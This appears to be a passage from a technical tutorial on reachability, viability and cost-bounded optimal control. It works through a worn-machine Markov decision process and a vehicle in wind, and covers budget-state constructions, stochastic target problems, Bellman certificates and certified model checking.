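The velocity is $u+d$, where $d$ is the wind and $|d|\le 0.5$. The vehicle contributes $-|W'|$ to the left-hand side and the wind adds back $0.5\,|W'|$, which gives $1-0.5\,|W'|=0$. The cost therefore changes by 2 per unit of distance, so $W(x)=2|x|$. From a distance of 2, the best cost is 4 with the wind and 2 without it.

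The limit of 3 is therefore achievable in the undisturbed model but cannot be guaranteed against the wind. A wind of strength $d$ leaves the vehicle with a speed of at least $1-d$, so it arrives within $2/(1-d)$, and the limit holds for winds up to one third. If the wind stays at 0.5, the limit holds only from distances up to 1.5.

The equation also depends on what the opponent can react to. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the disturbance a nonanticipative strategy, which can react to the controller's commands so far but not to future ones. For the vehicle, the order of choices makes no difference, because the wind adds to its velocity and the wind's best reply is always to push it away from the charger. Suppose instead that each side picks 1 or −1, and the product is the vehicle's speed towards the charger. An opponent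 who sees the vehicle's choice can pick the opposite sign every time and keep the vehicle from ever arriving. If the vehicle could see the opponent's choice first, it would match its sign and arrive in the shortest possible time. Letting the opponent choose second makes the guarantee safer, but it may be too pessimistic for a wind that doesn't react to the vehicle's commands.

Choi and colleagues use this game to compute the viability kernel under the worst disturbance. From any state outside that kernel, the disturbance can force the system out of the permitted states. Reachability researchers call these states the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set. "Reachable" can therefore describe both states from which a controller can reach a goal and states from which it cannot avoid a failure, so a reader has to check whether the controller or the disturbance is driving the system, and toward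 which set.

### Hard limits alongside the cost

When a vehicle must keep its cost down and never hit anything, the best cost jumps at the edge of the viability kernel. For the car approaching the wall at speed 2, the best cost can be finite from a distance of 2 but is infinite from 1.99, because no control avoids the wall from there. Such jumps make the equation for $V$ hard to use, and many results exclude them by assuming that the controls can always steer the system away from the boundary.

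The budget state avoids this assumption. Let $g(x)$ be positive in forbidden states and at most zero elsewhere. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, define an auxiliary function for a run that ends at time $T$:

$$\hat V(t,x,z)=\min_{u}\max\Big\{\text{cost from }t\text{ to }T-z,\ \max_{s\in[t,T]}g(x(s))\Big\}$$

The auxiliary function is at most zero if and only if some control keeps the cost within the budget $z$ and avoids the forbidden states. The best cost is the smallest such $z$, which Tayal and colleagues find by repeatedly halving an interval of budgets. Let $g$ be the distance past the wall's position. For the car at a distance of 1.99 with an ample budget, the auxiliary function is then 0.01, the amount by which the car would overshoot. The function passes gradually through zero where the best cost jumps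 to infinity.

With $\phi$ for any cost charged at the end, the equation and its boundary condition are

$$\min\Big\{-\partial_t\hat V-\min_u\big[\nabla_x\hat V\cdot f(x,u)-\ell(x)\,\partial_z\hat V\big],\ \hat V-g(x)\Big\}=0$$

$$\hat V(T,x,z)=\max\{\phi(x)-z,\ g(x)\}$$

At each point, either the value equals the present violation, $\hat V=g$, or it stays constant along the best path. The term $-\ell\,\partial_z\hat V$ accounts for the falling budget. According to *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022), the auxiliary function is Lipschitz continuous and the unique viscosity solution of its equation, and the best path for the auxiliary problem, started with a budget of exactly $V(t,x)$, is also a best path for the original problem. The calculation therefore gives a controller as well as a bound. *Lax Formulae for Efficiently Solving Two Classes of State-Constrained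 Optimal Control Problems* (2021) uses the same construction when the controller can choose its arrival time, as the vehicle can. The extra state makes the calculation larger, which matters for systems that already have many states.

Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi (2025), in *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies*, apply a related equation to a factory that sets its prices and advertising. They compute the capture basin, which is the set of starting levels of production and stock from which the factory can end in a target range while staying within its limits. They obtain this set directly from the values of one function, again without assuming that the controls can always steer away from the boundary.

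A budget can also limit how long a system breaks a less important rule. For example, a battery can run outside its recommended charge range for a short time, though this causes some wear. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, compute the states from which a system can reach its target under the worst disturbance while never breaking a hard constraint and breaking a soft one for at most a chosen total time. If a soft constraint covered half a unit of the vehicle's road, crossing that stretch would take a violation budget of 0.5 without wind and 1 with wind.

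This budget falls only inside the restricted stretch, at rate 1. The sudden change in rate breaks the Lipschitz assumption, so Mballo and colleagues approximate the resulting value function with a family of smoother ones. They prove that a violation budget of zero gives the ordinary set for hard constraints. They tested the method in simulated landings and in the emergency descent of a fixed-wing aircraft, both in wind.

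### A cheaper bound from forward reachable sets

A simpler bound for a finished controller needs only the forward reachable sets. Let $R_t$ be the set of states the system could be in after $t$ steps. Whatever path the run follows, its state at step $t$ is in $R_t$, so the cost of that step is at most the largest cost in $R_t$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{cost of any path}\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\max_{s\in R_t}\ \max_{a\in A(s)}c(s,a)$$

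where $A(s)$ contains the actions the controller might take in $s$. For the trained controller starting from Normal, the calculation is:

| Step | Possible states | Largest cost | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Normal, Worn | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Normal, Worn, Failed | 100 | 81 |
| 3 and later | Normal, Worn, Failed, ended | 100 at each step | 729 |

The sum is 815.5, nearly ten times the 82.9 of the highest-cost path. It is loose because it includes a failure at every step from step 2 on, although a machine can fail only once. The reachable sets show that failure is possible at step 2 and at step 3, but not that a single path can't fail at both.

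The lower bound computed from the smallest cost in each set is loose for a similar reason. From step 3 on, the run may have ended, so the smallest cost is zero. The bound is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while the lowest-cost path has a cost of 10.

Sorting the paths by when they fail removes most of the excess, lowering the bound from 815.5 to 86.5. A path that fails at step 2 costs at most 1 + 4.5 + 81 = 86.5. Paths that fail later cost at most 82.5, and paths that never fail cost at most 46. The remaining excess of 3.6 arises because the bound includes a repair at step 1, which a machine that fails at step 2 cannot have had. Tracking the accumulated cost as part of the state, which is the budget construction run forwards, would remove this excess too.

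The sum can be exact when every path incurs similar costs. Suppose the vehicle always drives towards the charger at full speed, against a wind between 0 and 0.5, and stops on arrival. After time $t$, its distance from the charger is between $2-t$ and $2-0.5t$, or zero once it has arrived. The largest running cost is 1 until the slowest path arrives at time 4, and the smallest is 1 until the fastest path arrives at time 2. Adding these costs over time gives an upper bound of 4 and a lower bound of 2, which are the true worst and best costs for this controller.

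Finding $R_t$ is itself a problem when the controller is a neural network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) presents a method that encloses the network's outputs between linear functions over the current set of states, then searches for the extreme next states those functions allow. Repeating this gives an enclosing set for each step. These sets can contain states the system never visits, which loosens the cost bound but cannot invalidate it, because a maximum over a larger set is never smaller. The calculation must also stop after finitely many steps. If no step costs more than 100 and $\gamma=0.9$, the steps after the first fifty add at most 5.2, which can be added to the bound.

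### What holds for every path

A bound from these calculations applies to every path the model allows, however unlikely. For a fixed controller, it covers every possible action and every disturbance within the stated range. If the controller has not yet been chosen, the bound guarantees that some controller can keep the cost within it against all those disturbances. A capture basin computed without disturbances guarantees only that some path meets the limit when there are none.

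*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the guarantee as applying to a specified model with bounded disturbances. If the headwind reaches 0.6 instead of 0.5, the vehicle may need 5 units of time, exceeding the bound of 4. If the headwind reaches 1, the vehicle may never arrive.

Within the model, the guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities. Raising the machine's wear probability from 0.1 to 0.15 pushes the trained controller's expected cost over the limit, but its costliest path still costs 82.9. That path would cost the same if continuing with a Worn machine led to failure once in a million steps instead of once in five. An engineer can therefore prove a bound on path cost by knowing what can happen, even with little data on how often it does.

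The drawback is that rare paths count as much as common ones. Always repairing a Worn machine rules out failure, but the machine could still wear out after every step in Normal, and that path costs 5.5/0.19 = 28.9. Any controller that might let a Worn machine continue allows a costlier path, in which the machine wears out early and then fails. So no controller can guarantee that every path from Normal costs less than 28.9. A limit of 15 on every path therefore cannot be met, even though the trained controller meets that limit on average.

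## From the cost of a path to expected cost

An operator who limits the average cost accepts that some runs will cost more than the limit. The budget construction instead requires every run to stay within the budget. It needs a budget of 28.95 when the machine starts in Normal, although the Bellman equations for a controller that always repairs a Worn machine directly give an expected cost of only 13.30.

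### The same budget for every outcome

The gap comes from the rule for updating the budget. After a cost of $c$, the remaining budget is $(z-c)/\gamma$ whatever state comes next, so it must be enough for the worst possible next state. The smallest sufficient budget from Normal is therefore 5.5/0.19 = 28.95, which is the cost of the costliest path when the controller always repairs, as found in the previous section.

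A budget of 15 is too small if the machine wears out after every step in Normal. The budget is 15.56 when the machine first reaches Worn, 11.92 the second time, 7.43 the third and 1.89 the fourth, but the fourth repair costs 5. The probability of four such wear events in a row is only one in ten thousand.

The same problem arises in finance, where the budget is an investor's starting wealth and the target is a payment due on a set date. Bouchard and Dang (2011) note in *Optimal Control versus Stochastic Target problems* that covering the payment in every outcome typically requires starting wealth that is infinite, or far larger than anything seen in practice.

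### Dividing the budget among outcomes

The remedy is to let the controller choose a different budget for each possible next state, provided that the average is right. If $z_{s'}$ is the budget for next state $s'$, the condition is

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,z_{s'}\le z$$

Suppose a Normal machine has a budget of 15. The current step costs 1, so the next budgets can average (15 − 1)/0.9 = 15.56. The controller can assign 17.00 to Worn and about 15.40 to Normal, since 0.1 × 17.00 + 0.9 × 15.40 = 15.56. Both budgets are enough, because the lowest achievable expected costs are 16.97 from Worn and 13.30 from Normal. If the machine wears out, repairing it costs 5 and leaves a budget of (17.00 − 5)/0.9 = 13.33, which is enough for Normal.

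The division works like insurance. The likely outcome gives up 0.16 of its budget so that the unlikely one can have an extra 1.44.

Budgets must also stay at or above zero. Without that rule, a controller's budget could start at 0, fall to −1.11 after one step and −2.35 after two, and keep falling forever.

With both rules in place, the smallest sufficient budget from a state $s$ equals its best achievable expected cost, $J^*(s)$. This budget is enough because, if each next state $s'$ receives $J^*(s')$, the Bellman equation guarantees that some action satisfies the condition. No smaller budget is enough. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that the starting budget is at least the expected cost of the first $n$ steps plus the discounted average of the remaining budgets. Since the remaining budgets are not negative, the starting budget covers the expected cost of the first $n$ steps for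 every $n$, and hence the expected cost of the whole run. The sufficient pairs of state and budget therefore form the region on or above the graph of $J^*$, just as the capture basin does for the cost of a path.

A starting budget of 15 no longer limits the cost of any single run. If the controller always repairs and starts with a budget of exactly 13.30, a run that stays in Normal costs 10 and gives up the remaining 3.30. A run that wears out after every step in Normal costs 28.95 and receives an extra 15.64. These transfers average to zero over all runs.

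Bouchard and Dang prove this equivalence for a very general class of problems with a fixed end date. They describe the transfers by a martingale, a random quantity whose expected future change is always zero. Write $G$ for the total cost under a controller and $M$ for a martingale. The lowest expected cost is then the lowest $y$ for which some controller and some martingale satisfy

$$y+M_T-M_0\ge G\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

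Taking averages on both sides removes the martingale and shows that $y$ is at least the expected cost. Conversely, let $M_t$ be the expected total cost given everything up to time $t$. Then $M_T=G$ and $M_0$ is the expected cost, so $y=M_0$ satisfies the condition exactly. The proof requires only that every controller's cost has a finite average and that the available martingales include $M_t$. The paper also proves that a best controller exists in one version of the problem exactly when it exists in the other.

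### Random motion in continuous time

Suppose random gusts now push the vehicle from the previous section. The standard model of such noise is Brownian motion, written $W$. Over a short time $h$, it moves by about $\sqrt h$ in either direction with equal probability. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, the state and the budget follow

$$dX=f(X,u)\,dt+\sigma(X,u)\,dW,\qquad dz=-\ell(X,u)\,dt+\alpha\,dW$$

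The controller chooses the command $u$ and the number $\alpha$, which divides the budget. After a short time $h$, the budget is $z-\ell h+\alpha\sqrt h$ if the gust goes one way and $z-\ell h-\alpha\sqrt h$ if it goes the other. The average is $z-\ell h$ for every $\alpha$.

The right choice follows from the slack $z-V(t,X)$, where $V$ is now the best achievable expected cost. When $V$ is smooth and the state has one dimension, the slack changes by

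$$-\Big(\ell+V_t+fV_x+\tfrac12\sigma^2V_{xx}\Big)dt+(\alpha-\sigma V_x)\,dW$$

where subscripts denote derivatives. A budget of exactly $V$ has no slack, so any remaining noise would push some outcomes below the required amount. The controller therefore has to set $\alpha=\sigma V_x$. The slack then avoids falling only if some command makes the first bracket zero or less. If a command could make it negative, a smaller budget would have been enough. Hence

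$$\min_u\Big\{\ell+V_t+fV_x+\tfrac12\sigma^2V_{xx}\Big\}=0$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for expected cost. It differs from the equation for a path by the term $\tfrac12\sigma^2V_{xx}$, which accounts for the noise.

The necessary $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a vehicle cannot steer, $\sigma=1$, and the cost is 1 if the vehicle is to the right of a line at the deadline and 0 otherwise. When the vehicle is on the line with time $r$ left, its expected cost is 0.5 and the slope of $V$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi r}$. The slope is about 0.4 with one unit of time left, 4 with a hundredth of a unit left and 40 with a ten-thousandth, so no fixed limit on $\alpha$ would work for every $r$. Most results in control theory assume that commands come from a bounded set, so the extra control $\alpha$ needs separate treatment.

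Machine failures are sudden jumps, which Brownian motion can't represent. Bouchard and Dang include jumps by letting the controller also choose how much the budget changes at each kind of jump. The budget then changes between jumps to compensate and keep its average right. *Backward Reachability Approach to State-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Problems for Jump Diffusion* (2020) extends the treatment of hard constraints described below to systems with jumps.

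### Stochastic target problems

These methods grew out of stochastic target problems. *Stochastic target problems, dynamic programming, and viscosity solutions* (2002) looks for the smallest starting value from which one quantity, such as an investor's wealth, can reach a random target at a set time.

Bouchard, Elie and Touzi (2008), in *Stochastic Target Problems with Controlled Loss*, relax the problem so that success need only have probability $p$. Let $X_T$ be the final state, let $Y_T$ be the final wealth, and let $G(X_T,Y_T)\ge0$ mean success. Their first result is that the smallest sufficient starting wealth stays the same if we replace the condition $\mathbb P[G(X_T,Y_T)\ge0]\ge p$ with

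$$\mathbf 1_{\{G(X_T,Y_T)\ge0\}}\ge P_T\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

The left-hand side is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. $P$ is a martingale that starts at $p$ and stays between 0 and 1, and the controller chooses how $P$ responds to the noise. For a control that succeeds with probability exactly $p$, a suitable $P$ is the probability of success given events so far, which ends at 1 or 0. Conversely, if the condition holds, averaging both sides shows that the success probability is at least $p$.

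The same argument covers expected loss if a non-decreasing function of $G$ replaces the 1 or 0. The result must have finite variance, and $P$ must stay within the range of possible average losses. Here $p$ is the required average, and a higher value is better for the investor.

A starting wealth is sufficient if some control ensures, with probability 1, that the wealth at any chosen later time is sufficient for the state reached by then. Bouchard and colleagues use this principle to derive an equation for the smallest sufficient wealth as a function of the state. This function can jump, so they prove the equation as two inequalities. The first applies to the function's lower limits and requires the function to be bounded near each point. The second applies to its upper limits and also requires that the controls removing the noise from the slack can change smoothly enough with the state.

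Under further assumptions, they also determine the necessary wealth in the limiting cases. It falls to zero as $p$ falls to 0, and rises to the amount needed for certain success as $p$ rises to 1. Just before the deadline, it is $p$ times the full target, so an investor who needs 100 and accepts a 60 percent chance of success needs about 60. A very large bet over a very short time can turn that 60 into either 100 or nothing, but only because the investor's position has no upper limit.

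Part of the result at $p=1$ depends on a comparison principle, which ensures that the equation has only one suitable solution. Bouchard and colleagues assume this principle. *A Comparison Principle for PDEs Arising in Approximate Hedging Problems* (2017) later proves one for their equation, in some cases by first rewriting it in a continuous form.

### Averages with hard constraints

A cost can be averaged over outcomes even when a state constraint applies to every outcome. In *State-constrained stochastic optimal control problems via reachability approach*, Picarelli, Bokanowski and Zidani (2014) minimize an expected cost while requiring the state to stay in a closed set $K$ with probability 1. They assume that costs are nonnegative and that the ordinary commands come from a closed and bounded set.

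If $\psi$ is the cost charged at the end, their theorem states that the best expected cost from $x$ is the smallest $z\ge0$ for which some choice of $u$ and $\alpha$ keeps $X$ in $K$ and ends with $z_T\ge\psi(X_T)$, both with probability 1. This turns the problem into a reachability problem in an enlarged state. To solve it, they choose a function $g_K$ that is zero in $K$ and positive outside, and compute

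$$w(t,x,z)=\inf_{u,\alpha}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max\{\psi(X_T)-z_T,\,0\}+\int_t^T g_K(X_s)\,ds\Big]$$

The first term is the shortfall at the end, and the second penalizes time spent outside $K$. The best expected cost is the smallest $z\ge0$ at which $w=0$, provided that some control attains the minimum. Otherwise, $w$ could be zero even though no single control makes both the expected shortfall and the expected penalty zero, because a sequence of controls with ever larger $\alpha$ brings them towards zero.

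In *A level-set approach for stochastic optimal control problems under controlled-loss constraints*, Bouveret and Picarelli (2018) need a minimizing control only where $w=0$. They show that one exists under suitable convexity assumptions, without a common bound on the size of $\alpha$.

The usual equation for $w$ includes a maximum over $\alpha$, and this maximum may be infinite. Picarelli and her co-authors therefore replace $\alpha$ with a direction on the unit circle, whose coordinates are bounded. They prove that $w$ is the rewritten equation's only continuous viscosity solution with at most linear growth. The method does not assume that the controls can always steer the system away from the edge of $K$.

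### Stochastic viability

Stochastic viability relaxes the constraints instead of averaging the budget. Doyen and De Lara define the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level $\beta$ as the set of starting states from which some controller respects all the constraints until time $T$ with probability at least $\beta$. Let $A$ be the set of permitted states and $q_t(x)$ the best achievable probability of staying in $A$ from time $t$ onward. With constraints that do not vary over time, their recursion is

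$$q_T(x)=\mathbf 1_A(x),\qquad q_t(x)=\mathbf 1_A(x)\,\max_u\,\mathbb E\big[q_{t+1}(x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ is 1 in $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The kernel is the set where $q_0(x)\ge\beta$. They assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, and that a best action always exists.

In Doyen and De Lara's example, a number starts at 0 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 40 steps. At each step the controller adds or subtracts 1, and a disturbance adds 1 with probability 0.01 or subtracts 1 with probability 0.01. From 0, the controller has to move to 1 or −1, and a disturbance in the same direction takes the number out of range. From 1 or −1, the controller can return to 0, and no disturbance in that step can push the number out. Let $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ be the probabilities of staying in range from 0 and from either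 edge. With one more step remaining, they become $0.01\,q(0)+0.98\,q(1)$ and $0.98\,q(0)+0.02\,q(1)$. Applying these formulas 40 times gives a probability of 82 percent from 0. Doyen and De Lara report 67 percent, but their equation for 0 leaves the number at 0 when there is no disturbance, although the controller has to move it.

This recursion does not use costs. If repairing the machine cost 60 instead of 5, the recursion would still select repair for every Worn machine, because this rules out failure. A controller that repairs every Worn machine would then have an expected cost of 58.72 from Normal, compared with 37.41 for one that never repairs.

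One could add the remaining budget to the state and treat exceeding it as a constraint violation. If every outcome has the same budget, the recursion then gives the highest achievable probability that a run's cost stays within the limit. This is a tail bound, which constrains the average cost only weakly.

### Expected cost from a failure probability

A failure probability does give some information about expected cost when costs have known bounds. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a run breaks the constraints. Suppose runs that respect them cost between $m_1$ and $M_1$, and the others cost between $m_2$ and $M_2$. Weighting the two groups by their probabilities gives

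$$(1-\delta)\,m_1+\delta\,m_2\ \le\ \mathbb E[C]\ \le\ (1-\delta)\,M_1+\delta\,M_2$$

If we know only that the failure probability is at most $\delta$, the upper bound still holds when $M_1\le M_2$. The lower bound becomes the smaller of $m_1$ and $(1-\delta)m_1+\delta m_2$.

The trained controller fails within fifty steps with probability 0.045. A run without a failure in that time costs at most 28.8 during the fifty steps and at most 0.5 afterward, for a total of at most 29.3. A run that fails in that time costs at most 82.9. The expected cost is therefore at most 0.955 × 29.3 + 0.045 × 82.9 = 31.7. Every run costs at least 10, so the expected cost is between 10 and 31.7. This range contains the true value of 13.91, but also many values above the operator's limit of 15.

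Failure probabilities for every period, rather than just one, give a better bound. If failure happens at step $\tau$, its discount factor satisfies $\gamma^\tau=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge\tau}\gamma^t$. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb P(\tau\le t)$$

The probabilities of failing by each step exactly determine the expected discounted cost of failure, which is 0.76 for the trained controller. The other costs of a run can still total as much as 28.95, so the upper bound on expected cost only falls to 29.7. Most of the uncertainty is about how often the machine needs repair, which failure probabilities cannot resolve.

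### What viability analysis adds to dynamic programming

For a single limit on expected cost, viability analysis gives the same number as the Bellman equation, whose solution is the smallest sufficient budget. Bouchard and Dang recover the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation from the target problem. Tracking the budget also makes the calculation larger, because a grid with 100 budget levels has 100 times as many points and the division of the budget is an extra control. The Bellman equation is therefore the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know whether an expected cost of 15 is achievable.

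Hard constraints are a better reason to use it, though mainly for continuous systems. For the machine, we can ban failure by deleting the option to continue in Worn, then solve the problem with ordinary dynamic programming. For a vehicle in random wind, the best expected cost can jump at the edge of the permitted region, and the penalty method of Picarelli and colleagues avoids solving an equation for a function with such jumps. *Optimal Control under Stochastic Target Constraints* (Bouchard, Elie and Imbert, 2009) treats a related case in which the constraint applies only at the final time.

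Viability analysis also gives the whole set of feasible budgets when there are several limits. Suppose again that a repair costs 60, and that the operator limits the expected number of failures, discounted like the costs, to 0.1. Always repairing has an expected cost of 58.72 and no failures. Never repairing has an expected cost of 37.41 and 0.305 expected discounted failures. A controller that chooses at the start never to repair with probability 0.33, and otherwise always repairs, just meets the failure limit at an expected cost of 51.72. The feasible pairs of budgets are those on or above the line between the two extremes. The controller has to divide each budget among the possible outcomes so that the shares have the right average. Bouveret and Picarelli do this in continuous time with a separate martingale for each limit. Their limits apply at different dates, so the number of extra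 controls falls as the dates pass.

Ordinary dynamic programming can find the same line by adding a penalty for each failure and varying its size. Never repairing is best when this penalty is below about 70, and always repairing is best when it is above. As with the permitted level of risk discussed earlier, no value of the penalty makes the mixture that meets the failure limit the only best choice.

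Without randomness, the frontier of feasible costs may curve inward, and weighted sums then miss part of it. Guigue (2012) proves that the set of feasible cost vectors is a viability kernel even in this case, if the system's velocity and running costs are bounded and vary smoothly enough with the state. He also gives a grid approximation that converges to this set.

Unlike a bound on every path, a divided budget depends on the probabilities. The controller above gave 17.00 to Worn and 15.40 to Normal because wear had a probability of 0.1. If that probability were 0.15, the same division would average 15.64, which is more than the 15.56 available. *Stochastic target games with controlled loss* (Bouchard, Moreau and Nutz, 2012) addresses this kind of uncertainty by requiring the controller to meet its expected-loss target whatever an opponent does. Its example is an investor who must limit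 losses without knowing the true probabilities.

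## Testing whether any controller can meet the requirement

Before training a controller, an engineer can check whether a limit on expected cost is achievable by calculating the lowest expected cost that any controller could have in the model. The highest expected cost is also useful, because every controller will meet any limit above it.

### The range of achievable costs

For the worn machine, the Bellman equations for the best cost are

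$$N=1+0.9\,(0.9N+0.1W)$$

$$W=\min\{5+0.9N,\ 1+0.9\,(0.2\times100+0.8W)\}$$

If repairing gives the minimum, the equations yield $N=13.30$ and $W=16.97$. Continuing once from Worn and then going back to repairing has an expected cost of 31.22, so repairing is better, as assumed.

The worst cost comes from never repairing, which gives $W=19/0.28=67.86$ and $N=37.41$. Repairing once would lower the cost from Worn to 38.67.

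The achievable expected costs from Normal therefore run from 13.30 to 37.41, and every value in between is achievable because the cost rises continuously with the probability of continuing in Worn. The cost reaches the operator's limit of 15 when that probability is 13.4 percent. An engineer whose controller has an expected cost of 16 knows that a better controller exists, so more training could help.

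### Inequalities instead of equations

A bound on the cost does not require solving the equations. Let $L$ be a bounded function of the state that satisfies, for every state and every action,

$$L(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')$$

Such a function is a lower certificate, and $L(s)$ is at most the expected cost of any controller from $s$. The proof is by repeated substitution. The inequality holds for whichever action the controller takes, so it holds on average over the first step:

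$$L(s_0)\le\mathbb E[c_0]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[L(s_1)]$$

The same inequality applies to $L(s_1)$, then to $L(s_2)$, and so on. After $n$ substitutions,

$$L(s_0)\le\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t c_t\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb E[L(s_n)]$$

Since $L$ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which leaves $L(s_0)\le V^\pi(s_0)$. This bound holds even if the controller acts at random, remembers the whole run or is a neural network, because the proof assumes only that its actions are allowed. Reversing the inequality gives an upper certificate $U$, and the same argument shows that no controller has an expected cost above $U(s_0)$.

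For the machine, the values (13, 16.5, 100) for Normal, Worn and Failed, in that order, are a lower certificate, and (37.5, 68, 100) are an upper certificate. In the table, "next" is the one-step cost plus the discounted expected next value.

| State and action | Lower value | Next | Upper value | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13 | 13.015 | 37.5 | 37.495 |
| Worn, repair | 16.5 | 16.7 | 68 | 38.75 |
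| Worn, continue | 16.5 | 30.88 | 68 | 67.96 |
| Failed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For example, the lower entry for Normal is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 16.5) = 13.015. Each lower value is at most the number beside it, and each upper value is at least that number.

The lower certificate proves that no controller has an expected cost below 13 from Normal. If the operator asks for 12, the engineer can refuse before training a network. The upper certificate proves that no controller has an expected cost above 37.5, so any network would meet a limit of 40 and nobody would need to inspect the network to confirm this.

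Neither certificate shows that 15 is achievable. To show that, the upper inequality needs to hold for only one action in each state, because a controller can take those actions. The values (13.5, 17.2, 100) satisfy it with repair as the action in Worn, since the next values, 13.483 for Normal and 17.15 for Worn, are lower. The best cost is therefore between 13 and 13.5, so the limit of 15 is achievable. Similarly, a lower inequality that holds for one action in each state shows that some controller costs at least that much. The values (37, 67, 100) satisfy it with continue in Worn, so the bound of 37.5 on the worst cost is at most 0.5 too high.

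The inequalities that define a lower certificate are linear in the unknown values, so linear programming can find the largest lower certificate. This certificate equals the best cost, because the best cost satisfies the inequalities and no lower certificate can exceed it.

### Stopping too early

Value iteration is the round-by-round calculation used earlier for the trained controller, but with a minimum over actions in each round. People often stop when a round changes the values by less than some small tolerance. For the machine, starting from zero in Normal and Worn with a tolerance of 0.01, this first happens in round 48, when the value for Normal is 13.22. An engineer who stopped there would conclude that a limit of 13.25 is achievable, although the best cost is 13.30.

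The remaining error is about nine times the last change, because each later change is 0.9 times the one before, and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. In a discounted problem, the engineer can bound the remaining error by multiplying the largest last change by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. No such general factor exists without discounting. For the trained controller's undiscounted cost of 1,540, a last change of 0.01 still leaves an error of about 10.6.

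Value iteration can give the same value for the starting state in every round and still be wrong. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the controller picks a whole number, which then falls by one at each step. The controller's goal is to keep the number from reaching 1. For any fixed number of steps, it can pick a number large enough to succeed, so the lowest probability of reaching 1 is zero in every round of value iteration. But every whole number eventually falls to 1, so over unlimited time the probability is 1.

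Two-sided iteration avoids guessing when to stop. It runs value iteration from a lower certificate and from a function that satisfies the upper inequality for some action in each state. For the machine, (0, 0, 100) and (100, 100, 100) will do. Larger values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation can never produce smaller values on the left, so each round preserves the inequalities. The engineer can therefore stop after any round and have a valid pair of bounds on the best cost from Normal:

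| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.54 | 43.19 |
| 23 | 12.09 | 20.90 |
| 38 | 13.05 | 14.87 |
| 100 | 13.302 | 13.306 |

After 23 rounds, the lower bound rules out a limit of 12. After 38, the upper bound proves that 15 is achievable.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that calculate probabilities and expected costs in models like this one. A proof that depends on such a program is only as reliable as the program. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in other software they use. The paper proposes that the model checker produce a certificate, which a much simpler program can then check state by state.

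They focus on the undiscounted cost of a run until it reaches a target, and count the cost as infinite if it never does. Here, the inequalities alone can give a false bound. Suppose the operator could also park a Worn machine at no cost, leaving it Worn. A claimed best cost of 0 from Worn passes the inequality for parking, since 0 ≥ 0 + 0. But a machine parked forever never reaches the target, so its cost is infinite, and the true best cost from Worn is 105.

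Their certificates therefore include a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The target has rank zero, and the ranks show that a run can make progress towards it:

| Claim | Cost inequality | Condition on ranks where the claimed cost is finite |
|---|---|---|
| The best cost is at most $U$ | holds for some action | one such action can lead to a lower rank |
| The worst cost is at most $U$ | holds for every action | every action can lead to a lower rank |
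| The best cost is at least $L$ | holds for every action | none |
| The worst cost is at least $L$ | holds for some action | none |

The ranks in the upper two rows must be finite. The claim about the parked machine fails because parking is the only action that satisfies the cost inequality, and it leads back to the same state. A finite lower bound needs no ranks because a controller either reaches the target with probability 1, which makes the leftover term in the proof vanish, or has infinite cost. An infinite lower bound needs a different ranking function to show that the run might never reach the target.

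Discounted costs fit this scheme too. If we treat the discount as a random stopping time, every non-target state can reach the target in one step, so it can have rank 1. This is why the machine's certificates needed no ranking function.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved the certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a checker that works with exact fractions. They also extended Storm, an existing model checker, to produce certificates. The checks exposed bugs in the team's own code. However, they have not verified the code that builds the model from its description or the code that exports and reads the files, so a mistake in the model could still pass the checker.

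Exact fractions matter because rounding can make a certificate invalid. The machine's best costs are 1450/109 from Normal and 1850/109 from Worn. Rounded to the nearest thousandth, they become 13.303 and 16.972, which satisfy neither set of inequalities. They fail as lower values because the next value in Normal is 13.3029, which is below 13.303, and as upper values because the next value in Worn is 16.9727, which is above 16.972. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, two-sided iteration with ordinary computer rounding also produced many invalid certificates. Rounding lower values down and upper values up helped, as did moving only part of the way to the new values in each iteration.

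They tested the method on 366 models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection, and on 71 models in which a controller can keep the system in some set of states forever. They required the bounds to agree to within one part in a million. Using an exact algorithm and a version of two-sided iteration with both remedies, they certified 396 instances out of a reported total of 447, although the two groups add up to 437.

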